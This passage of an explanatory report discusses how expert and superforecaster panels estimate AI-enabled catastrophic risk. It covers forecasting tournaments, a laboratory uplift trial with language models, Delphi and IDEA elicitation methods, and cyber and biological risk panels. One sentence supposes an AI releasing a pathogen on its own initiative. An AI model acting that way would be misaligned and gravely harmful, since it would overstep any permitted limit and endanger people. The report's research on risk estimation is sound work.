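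Panels also shrink. Williams counts 14 biorisk experts in the survey before XPT and seven in the one after it, so the final view of "the biorisk experts" is the view of seven people. A larger panel would reduce the effect of who happened to be asked, but it wouldn't fill gaps in the whole field's knowledge. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

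Experts need training in small probabilities because rounding alone can distort a weight. If cyber offence adds 0.3 percentage points to the yearly risk and persuasion adds 0.03, with equal severity, their weights should be 0.91 and 0.09. An expert who thinks in whole percentages may write 1% for both, which would make the weights equal. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock note that people tend to give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and to ignore them otherwise. They propose practising on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds and breaking rare events into steps. A 0.03% chance might be split into a 10% chance that someone tries, a 3% chance that the attempt works and a 10% chance that the result spreads, each of which is easier to think about than 0.03%.

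They also recommend checking whether answers fit together. A common mistake is to give a set of events a lower probability than the sum of its separate parts. In XPT, the experts put the risk of pathogens killing a large share of humanity higher than the superforecasters did, but the two groups largely agreed on the chances of laboratory leaks and bioweapon attacks. Williams suggests that one or both groups had failed to connect the total with its parts, or that the experts had in mind something the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own initiative. An organiser who notices such a gap during the exercise can ask the forecasters to explain it.

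It is doubtful that training carries over to catastrophes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that a century of research has shown how hard it is to transfer a skill even between problems that differ only superficially.

### The 2022 tournament, three years on

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage tournament (XPT) that ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. It covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons, then joined teams, which compiled the best arguments for their median forecast and for higher and lower ones. The tournament rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers kept questions about pandemics wiping out much of humanity out of the discussions because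 they feared these might give someone harmful ideas, and asked them in separate surveys.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two trivial rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

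The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the experts did better on AI and the superforecasters did better on climate technology. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened and the superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the experts had given 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected more change in all of these cases, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology,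 so either group could have come out ahead with a different mix of questions.

The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the same advance in language models lay behind all of them. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities would make the actual outcome about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If they were bound to happen together or not at all, only the least expected one would count, and the ratio would be about 4. That still favours the experts, but it is a weak reason to fill an AI panel with them.

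### Forecasting a laboratory trial

Forecasting test scores or hydrogen prices is a different task from estimating uplift, which is what setting a weight requires. Forecasters have had one good test of their ability to estimate uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to carry out tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading language models of summer 2025 with the safety filters off. Nobody gave the participants protocols or told them which materials to use.

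Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. The models did seem to help people make partial progress. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more of the people with models than without, and 69% of those with models succeeded at growing human cells, against 55% of the others. In an analysis of all the tasks combined, planned after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models raised success at a typical task 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial therefore suggests little or moderate help, and makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and those users.

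Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. The last two columns below are calculated from the medians.

| | Internet only | With language models | Points added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
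| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, and this is true of their predictions for the two success rates. But the virologists' main error was overestimating how well beginners would do, both with and without AI. They predicted the ratio between the two rates better than the superforecasters did, and their estimate was close to the 1.4 from the combined analysis. When the help from AI is measured in percentage points, the two groups were about equally wrong. The group that best predicts success rates is therefore not necessarily the one that best predicts uplift.

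The ranking is uncertain in any case. None of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested reached the usual level of statistical significance, although the order of the three groups held in more than 75% of their resamplings of the data. All 77 people also predicted the same single trial. If the laboratory had been a little easier to work in, the virologists might have looked like the best judges.

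Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Their estimates of outbreak risk were now much closer together. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that information builds consensus, but the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, so some may have moved towards the group rather than the evidence. Their new forecasts may also be too narrow. For a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, the middle half of the forecasts put the success rate of the group with AI between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, one extra success changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points, so chance alone could easily take the result outside that range.

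### Underestimating AI progress

The same institute has found forecasters too cautious about AI test scores. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked the LEAP panel how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader's comment beneath the post fairly points out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five solved, and that earlier models had already solved three of them between them, though never more than one each. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached 33% years earlier than the median expert predicted.

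Something similar happened in spring 2026 with the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a system completes at a given success rate, here 80%. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system had a time horizon of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress expected for the year had happened in under three weeks. In the same survey, the superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon by 2028 and the experts by 2030, so the superforecasters had become the less cautious group on this question.

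Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This counts against excluding industry figures because of their interests. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in a 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. The AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that the measurable indicators were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%.

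Organisers who know of a consistent bias can correct for it. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), for example, adjusts its political experts' forecasts for their measured pessimism. On an AI risk panel, a correction like that could easily make some forecasts worse. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks but overestimated how much it would help people in the laboratory trial, so raising every AI forecast to correct the first error would have increased the second.

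The second error matters more for weights. Forecasters who are wrong about benchmarks are mostly wrong about when AI will reach a given capability level, which matters less when the question states the level, as a well-designed one does. The laboratory trial tested how much uplift a level provides, but so far only in biology. If forecasters overestimate uplift in biology but judge it correctly in cyber offence, biology's weight will be too high, and detecting this would require comparable trials in the other fields.

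### From the short run to catastrophe

XPT's results give little support for identifying the most accurate panellists on short-run questions and trusting them on catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute staff found correlations close to zero, none of them significant, between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-run risks. Selecting the most accurate participants would therefore have left the long-run estimates roughly where they were. Short-run skill may have no bearing on the long run, or the 38 questions, many about unlikely events that didn't happen, may have been too few to separate people of similar skill. There is weak evidence of a small difference in the laboratory forecasts. The 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18% before they knew the result, against 0.3% for the whole group, but Parry and colleagues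 acknowledge that the cutoff of 15 was arbitrary.

Accuracy on short-run questions may also be a weak guide to accuracy on long-run ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the XPT participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that suits them when no result will soon prove them wrong. If so, short-run questions test people when they are most careful. This applies to the sceptics too, since four months of argument hardly changed either side's views.

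A sceptic can go further and argue that nobody can ever validate such forecasts. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.3% and another at 0.03%. Each year without a catastrophe favours the second expert by a factor of only 0.9997/0.997, or about 1.003, so it would take around 1,100 such years to reach odds of 20 to 1. Each forecast of AI-driven harm up to 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) will have at most one outcome to check it against. Weights are even harder to validate, because a weight compares two worlds and only one of them will ever exist.

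Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that accuracy fades with distance but reply that a good deal nearby can still be tested. They look for early events whose outcome would change people's minds. For an event $A$ that resolves soon and a later outcome $X$, they define an evidence ratio,

$$E_A = \frac{\left|\,\bar p(X \mid A) - \bar p(X \mid \text{not } A)\,\right|}{\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_A + \sigma_{\text{not } A}\right)}$$

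The numerator is the gap between the panel's average forecast of $X$ if $A$ happens and its average forecast if $A$ doesn't. The $\sigma$ terms measure how much panellists disagree in each case, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. In their illustration, the chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 is 45% if AI does well on a coding test by 2030 and 10% if it doesn't. If panellists' answers varied by 10 points in each case, the ratio would be about 3.5. Whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series doesn't change the forecast, so that question scores zero. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to search for questions of this type that would resolve by 2030.

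For questions that may never resolve, the same three researchers propose having separate teams predict each other's median forecast, which the organisers can score the next day. They cite experiments in which such predictions were often as accurate as direct forecasts of events. But they acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share a misconception, and a panel drawn from one professional circle is especially prone to this.

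How experts respond to evidence is easier to test, and organisers can do some of the testing before any outcome is known. Suppose an expert puts the yearly risk of an outbreak at 0.3%. She gives a 30% chance that next year's laboratory trial will show a large effect, which would raise her estimate to 0.6%, and a 70% chance that it won't, which would lower it to 0.1%. The weighted average of those two estimates is 0.25%, which doesn't match her present 0.3%, so she should revise at least one of her numbers. When the result comes in, the organisers can check whether she changes her estimate as much as she said she would. Parry and colleagues collected such conditional forecasts before the trial ended, and any panel could do the same before a scheduled test.

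LEAP's panellists have revised their forecasts in a plausible direction in response to events. Forecasting Research Institute staff asked 264 experts and superforecasters in 2025, and again nine months later, how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39, after AI had repeatedly beaten expectations. No one can tell before 2040 whether the rise was large enough. In the laboratory study, nearly half of the people who answered twice didn't change their outbreak estimate, despite a result that had surprised most of the group. They may have been stubborn, or they may have sensibly judged that models from mid-2025 were weak evidence about 2028.

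These tests can identify a panellist who is careless with probabilities or doesn't change their mind in response to evidence, and can show that a whole group misjudges uplift. They can't check the panel's estimates of how much uplift raises the risk of catastrophe. The forecasters in the laboratory study thought that a fivefold rise in novices' success would roughly double the risk of a large outbreak. Repeating the trial could show whether the fivefold rise happens, but whether the risk then doubles depends mostly on how many people want to cause an outbreak and whether anyone stops them.

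## Running the estimation rounds

Most procedures follow roughly the same order. The organisers send each panel member a briefing pack. The members write down their first estimates and reasons alone, learn the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. Procedures differ in whether the experts talk to each other before revising and whether the group has to agree on an answer.

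### The briefing pack

The pack contains the exact questions and the evidence that every expert should see before answering. In the procedure that Murray, Barrett and colleagues designed for AI risk, experts receive the full risk model, reports of past incidents, figures for how often similar events have happened, and advice on forecasting. For the main question, they estimate how likely an attacker would be to succeed with an AI system when the hardest task the system can solve is a named benchmark task. Experts assume that the system succeeds at that task more than nine times out of ten, also handles easier tasks, and mostly fails at harder ones. The organisers ask them to consider what else such a system could probably do, because the skills needed for one task are only a small part of what an attacker could use.

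Any estimate in the pack may pull the experts' answers towards it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues tested this on one cybersecurity specialist, who reviewed their estimates of how often each stage of an attack succeeds without AI. They had falsified three of the twelve probabilities, along with the reasoning behind them, and he objected to all three. For one stage, they had replaced their own figure of 50% with 85%. He called the false figures "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. They conclude that the review process works, but they had warned him that some values might be false, a warning reviewers don't normally get. Seeing 85% first may also have influenced his 60%. A better test would give two groups of experts different figures and compare their answers.

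The pack has to include baseline figures, since experts can't estimate how much AI adds without them. It's probably best to hold back other estimates, such as a previous panel's, until after the first round.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

In a classic Delphi exercise, the experts never meet. IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi that adds a discussion among the experts. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018), in which the protocol's developers present it to ecologists, describes it as a combination of the most valuable steps from earlier procedures. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) also has the group settle on a single answer.

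| | Classic Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | Private | Private | Private |
| Anonymity | Kept throughout | Lost in part once the experts talk | Largely given up, since the experts meet |
| Discussion | None, as the organisers pass on written reasons | Led by a facilitator | Led by a facilitator |
| Revision | Private, over two or more rounds | Private, usually once | Made by the group together |
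| Agreement | Hoped for, but the result is a statistical summary | Not sought, as the organisers combine the answers mathematically | Required |

Anonymity protects experts from group pressure, but exchanging written summaries is slow, and two experts can easily fail to notice that they have understood a question differently. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues explain that the discussion in IDEA is meant to clarify ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking.

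In SHELF, group members agree on a probability distribution that an impartial observer could reasonably hold after listening to the discussion. They don't have to adopt it as their own belief. Suppose four experts put a probability at 50% and two put it at 10%. An organiser using IDEA might report the average, 37%, and list the six answers beside it. A SHELF group might instead agree on a wide distribution that covers both views.

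IDEA has a practical advantage for risk weights because it keeps each expert's own answers, which are needed to calculate the ratios that determine that expert's weights. Separate group distributions for cyber offence and biological assistance don't show whether the experts who gave high figures for one also gave high figures for the other. Organisers who prefer SHELF should therefore keep the private first estimates.

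### Four numbers for each estimate

People asked for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the truth tend to give one that is too narrow. IDEA's four-point question addresses this by letting experts choose their own level of confidence. Experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Thinking about the extremes first should make them consider reasons for both low and high values before they commit to a best guess. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) adopted this format because the protocol's developers had found that it reduces systematic errors in stated confidence.

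The ranges can't be compared directly, since one expert may be 60% confident in hers and another 95% confident in his. Organisers therefore stretch or shrink each range to a common level. If $L$, $U$ and $B$ are the lowest value, highest value and best guess, $c$ is the stated confidence and $c'$ is the common level, the new limits are

$$L' = B - (B - L)\,\frac{c'}{c}, \qquad U' = B + (U - B)\,\frac{c'}{c}$$

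Suppose an expert's best guess is 40%, and she is 60% confident that the true value lies between 30% and 55%. To convert this to a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance from her best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower distance grows from 10 points to 15 and the upper one from 15 to 22.5, so the range becomes 25% to 62.5%.

This rule is simple but rather crude. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of her best guess, the right multiplier would be about 1.95, and the range would run from about 20% to 69%. The rule can also produce impossible values. An expert who gives 2% as the lowest value and 10% as the best guess, with 50% confidence, gets a lower limit of −4.4%, which the organisers have to cut off at zero. Rescaling also doesn't correct poor calibration. If the truth falls inside an expert's "60%" ranges only 40% of the time, her rescaled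 range will still be too narrow.

Experts also need to know what their range should cover. A criminal group's chance of success varies from one attack to the next, depending on the group's skill and the victim's defenses. In the procedure that Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe, the range covers only the expert's uncertainty about the average success rate, not this variation. An expert who includes the variation will give a much wider range than one who doesn't, even if both are equally sure of the average.

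### The two-hour pilot

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tested a short version of IDEA in an online workshop to estimate how likely a criminal group would be to create and deploy working malware with the help of an AI system. The experts judged this from the hardest task the system could solve in Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles. Difficulty was measured by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve a puzzle. The five questions used puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. At the time, leading models reliably solved most puzzles with times up to about half an hour and very few beyond that, so four of the five questions concerned systems that didn't exist yet.

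The organisers invited twenty people who knew both AI and cybersecurity. Eleven accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two more had to leave after an hour. Conversations after the workshop revealed that another two had misunderstood the question, so the organisers discarded their answers. Five complete sets of estimates remained, three from one discussion group and two from the other. The organisers had split the experts up because people in groups of more than five tend not to get a full hearing. They put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups and included people from the public and private sectors in both.

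For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and enter a probability with a short reason. They then spent five minutes looking at the other answers in their group and discussing them, and had two and a half minutes to revise their own. They gave a single probability each time instead of answering the four-point question. All started from the same baseline, a 25% chance of success without AI. The table lists the answers of the five experts who completed the exercise, in the same order in each cell.

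| Fastest human time | Group A, first (%) | Group A, revised (%) | Group B, first (%) | Group B, revised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 min | 30, 35, 27 | 28, 28, 28 | 25, 25.5 | 25.5, 25.5 |
| 42 min | 55, 35, 42 | 45, 35, 45 | 27, 30 | 27, 28 |
| 2 h 3 min | 40, 30, 50 | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| 4 h 4 min | 55, 40, 60 | 60, 55, 60 | 35, 32 | 33, 33 |
| 5 h 30 min | 65, 70, 75 | 70, 70, 75 | 37, 38 | 38, 38 |

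The largest revision came from a third member of group B, whose answers stop after the second puzzle. This expert gave 75% for the 7-minute puzzle and changed it to 30% after the discussion. The reason wasn't recorded, but the expert most likely misread the question, since they began at 25.1% on the next, harder puzzle. 75% is also the chance that the criminals fail without AI, so the expert may have answered the question backwards. The revision lowered the group's average from 42% to 27%. The median was 25.5% both times, so using medians would have protected the group's estimate from the mistake even without a discussion.

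The discussions didn't bring the two groups' views closer together. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a system that can solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B argued that puzzles are isolated problems, while real malware development involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of an AI system. The groups met separately, so neither had to answer the other's argument.

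Within each group, every discussion brought the answers closer together unless they were already identical. But the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 points on the four-hour puzzle and stayed at about 33 points on the hardest one. An organiser who ran only group B would have seen two experts agree on exactly 38% and might have thought the question was settled.

This disagreement is large enough to change a risk weight substantially. Group A estimates that the most capable system raises the success rate by 47 percentage points from the 25% baseline, while group B estimates 13. Suppose that expected damage rises in proportion to the success rate, and that all other capabilities together add as much harm as group B thinks cyber offence does. Cyber offence would then get a weight of 0.5 using group B's estimate and 0.78 using group A's. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues pooled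 the two groups' answers into a single curve, but they attribute much of its uncertainty to this split.

The schedule may have made the split worse. The experts held a discussion after every puzzle, so only their first answers on the first puzzle were independent of the group. By the last puzzle, one member of group B wrote that, because of the discussion, they were thinking more about whether the puzzle resembled a real network and less about whether it was hard. That is a good reason to change an approach, but it means the later "first" estimates already contained the group's shared view.

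Some participants said afterwards that going through the puzzles from easiest to hardest had inclined them to raise their estimate each time. The pilot can't show how strong this effect was, because estimates ought to rise with the system's ability anyway. Participants could resist it, since group A's average fell from 42% to 39% between the second puzzle and the third, which one member considered more tedious than creative. Giving some experts the puzzles in random order would help separate the two causes, but they would need reminding that a system able to solve a hard puzzle can also solve the easier ones.

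Participants also asked how well defended the victim was, how much time the criminals had, and whether the system could solve the puzzle every time or had solved it once. Experts had been answering with slightly different assumptions. The nine-times-out-of-ten rule in the later procedure answers the third question, and a short rehearsal with two or three outsiders would probably have raised all three.

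### The larger cyber study

SaferAI followed its pilot with a much more demanding exercise. Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on a scenario in which organised criminals attack a small business with ransomware, which locks the victim's files until the victim pays. Ten quantities in the scenario could change with AI, including the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the cost of recovery.

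Each expert estimated all ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. Each estimate consisted of four numbers, so every expert had to give 200 numbers in the first round alone, along with written reasons. Murray, Barrett and colleagues estimate that one scenario takes up to a month of part-time work. They reduced the work somewhat by not asking about stages that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, since AI could improve those only a little. Even so, the human panel covered only one of the project's nine scenarios, and simulated panels supplied the estimates for the rest. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, observe that most organisers have to balance best practice against practical constraints. Here the main constraint was the time of a few specialists.

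The experts completed the whole first round separately before meeting, which avoided the pilot's problem with later estimates. The organisers then looked for the quantities on which the answers differed most and brought the panel together for an online workshop. Superforecasters led the discussion and questioned the experts about their reasons. Afterwards, the experts revised their estimates in their own time.

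Some disagreements at the workshop had little to do with AI. Several experts expected AI to bring new criminals into the ransomware business, because it would do the technical work for them. Others thought that newcomers lack reputation and connections more than skill, since victims are more likely to take threats from a known group seriously. The panel was also deeply divided over whether AI would make victims more likely to pay. Many members said they couldn't tell from a system's score on security puzzles how well it would negotiate a ransom. Without a test of negotiation, another round of estimates on that question would be unlikely to help.

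Experts disagreed much more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about these quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. Murray, Quarks and colleagues point out that the difference between quantities and probabilities may partly be an effect of the scale, because a probability can't exceed 100% while a number of attacks has no upper limit. The distinction matters less for weights because the estimates are multiplied together, so a threefold disagreement about the number of attacks changes the result as much as a threefold disagreement about their chance of success.

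They also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group were less sure of themselves. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between how wide the expert's ranges were and how far the expert's best guesses were from the group's average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts widened their ranges when they were far from the others and some hardly did. This check is useful, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because an expert with better information than the rest has good reason to be both far from the average and confident.

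Two of the oddities looked more like mistakes. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five capability levels of one quantity. Either could be a considered opinion, but a spreadsheet that flags such answers during entry would at least prompt the expert to explain them.

Total risk, calculated from the panel's answers, rose steadily with task difficulty. Murray, Quarks and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the experts saw all the tasks together, which could have encouraged them to give neatly rising estimates. Participants in the pilot had raised much the same concern.

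### Whether revision improves accuracy

Experts' answers can converge, as they did in RAND's bombing study, without getting closer to the truth. Even when individual experts become more accurate, the group's answer may not. Suppose the true value is 30 and three experts say 20, 30 and 70, for an average of 40. If each moves halfway to the average, the answers become 30, 35 and 55. The experts' average error falls from about 17 points to 10, but the group's average is still 40. It improves only if the experts furthest from the truth move more than the others. If the third expert discovers a mistake and changes 70 to 40 while the others keep their original answers, the average drops to 30.

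Revision should therefore help most when a panel member has misread the question or lacks a fact that another knows, and least when everyone has the same evidence but interprets it differently, as the pilot's two groups did with the hardest puzzles.

The evidence that revision can improve accuracy comes from questions with checkable answers, such as Dalkey's almanac questions, on which the group's median tended to improve. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues cite research on IDEA which found that discussion made answers more accurate. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a forecasting exercise in which 76 people, randomly divided into eight groups, estimated 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The researchers could later compare these estimates with what happened. Using eight groups can also show how much an answer depends on which group's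 discussion an expert happened to join, for which the pilot's two small groups could give only weak evidence.

The value of a third or fourth round is less clear. Murray, Quarks and colleagues write that repeated rounds improve the estimates in most human Delphi studies, but did not in their simulated panels. Yet four months of argument in the XPT hardly moved either side on AI risk. A second round gives experts their first chance to correct mistakes and learn from each other. By a third, they have little left to respond to except the group's opinion, unless someone has brought new evidence.

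Organisers can ask experts why they revised each estimate. An expert might have misread the question, learned a new fact or felt doubt about being far from everyone else. Organisers could also show half the panel only the other members' numbers and the other half only their arguments. If the group that saw only numbers converged just as much as the other, the convergence would probably be due more to conformity than to learning.

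## What panels have said about cyber, biological, AI research and other capabilities

By mid-2026, three expert panels had put numbers on catastrophic risks involving AI. They were a Delphi study led by researchers at MIT, a survey about biological risk, and the ninth wave of LEAP. None of them asked for risk weights, but their probabilities are what someone building a combined score would probably reach for. The questions behind those probabilities differ a great deal:

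| Question | Harm that counts | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (Delphi) | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to rights, democracy or the environment | Five years to September 2030 | 21% (mean) |
| Human-caused epidemic (biorisk survey) | More than 100,000 deaths | The year 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% with certain AI capabilities (median expert) |
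| AI-driven harm event (LEAP) | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Up to the end of 2050 | 62% (median expert) |
| AI-related catastrophe (LEAP) | Death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start | Up to 2100 | 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid progress (median expert) |

### A one-in-five chance of catastrophe by 2030

Saeri and colleagues recruited their 272 experts from 37 countries and surveyed them from September to November 2025. Nearly half worked at universities, and only 4% at leading AI companies. Of the 272, 214 completed every round. Experts judged severity only in fields they claimed to know, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems.

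The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Raters | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
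| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Power centralization means AI concentrating wealth and control in a few hands, and competitive dynamics means developers or states releasing unsafe systems because they are racing each other.

The intervals show how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar people, and they are much narrower than the range of the experts' answers. For 84 raters to produce an interval of 15.1% to 27.5%, the standard deviation of their answers (roughly, the typical distance from the average) must have been almost 30 percentage points. Since nobody can answer less than zero, that much spread around an average of 21% requires a minority of very high answers. For example, if one rater in seven had said 90% and everyone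 else 10%, the spread would be about this large, and the median would be 10%, half the published figure. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed sharply on the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks without a historical record, such as dangerous capabilities. Because they report averages and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, the Delphi figures would probably look higher even if the two sets of experts had identical views.

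"Catastrophe" also covers many kinds of harm. The severity scale lists ten, and according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, the experts were told to use the highest severity level whenever several kinds were possible. A total surveillance state and an infrastructure collapse that leaves several countries without power both count as catastrophic. A risk can therefore get a high probability even if each kind of harm is unlikely, since ten independent 2% chances amount to about an 18% chance of at least one. The ten harms also differ in size. Saeri and colleagues concede that a permanent authoritarian takeover may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

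Some of the experts' written comments suggest that they also disagreed about whether the harm has to come from a single disaster. One wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks already cause far more than $20 billion of damage a year and called that amount the catastrophic level, though the scale has no such level. The expert had presumably divided $100 billion by five years and was adding up the damage from every attack. On that reading, a catastrophe is almost certain and may already be under way. Someone who pictured one enormous attack might reasonably put the probability at 5%. The published average combines answers based on both readings, in unknown proportions.

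### Where each capability went

The study's categories are a bigger obstacle to weighting capabilities than its definition of catastrophe. They mostly describe how harm comes about, and one capability can appear in several of them. For example, cyber offence falls under "weapons and cyberattacks" when a person uses AI as a weapon, but under "dangerous capabilities" when the harm could equally come from misuse, a misaligned system or an accident.

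The experts didn't always keep to this distinction. One justified a rating for dangerous capabilities by citing casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which is surely the deliberate use of a weapon. The chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the two categories could therefore be as low as 21.5%, if they cover the same events, or as high as 42.5%, if they never coincide. The figures also don't separate cyber offence from biological assistance, because "weapons and cyberattacks" includes both, along with autonomous, chemical and nuclear weapons. Nor does the category distinguish a state weapons programme from a lone attacker with a commercial chatbot.

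The range of possible values for the total risk is even wider across the whole list. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or higher if the 18 risks rated at 10% or more were independent, but it could be close to 21.5% if they all came from the same few events. The experts never estimated the total, and the researchers warn against calculating one from the separate figures, according to the study's press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

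Any weights based on these figures would change under the mitigation scenario, in which companies and governments make unspecified "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Every risk estimate fell, and the largest falls were among the risks that had started highest. Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether the experts thought those risks were easier to reduce, knew of measures already under way, or had more room to lower a high number.

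The estimated chance of catastrophe from environmental harm, which includes the energy use of data centres, ended at 12%, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks. Weights proportional to these estimates would treat the two categories as equally dangerous, based on ratings of environmental harm from 34 people.

Ranking the risks by how many experts chose them as a top concern gives a different order again. Besides the mismatch over overreliance, competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity but wasn't among the five most common concerns. Power centralization was the second most common, chosen by 23.5% of experts. Saeri and colleagues suggest that dangers outside people's own fields may seem more vivid to them, or that the experts cared about harms the severity scale doesn't fully capture. An organiser who is still deciding which harms to count should probably read the list of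 concerns first, but one who wants to weight expected deaths should ignore it.

### Risk from AI, or risk with AI in it

Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, presented the Delphi results on the EA Forum. A reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. He suggested that if they would hardly change, AI might not have increased the risks at all, and might only have become associated with them because it is becoming part of practically everything. Slattery, one of the study's lead researchers, had not replied by late July 2026.

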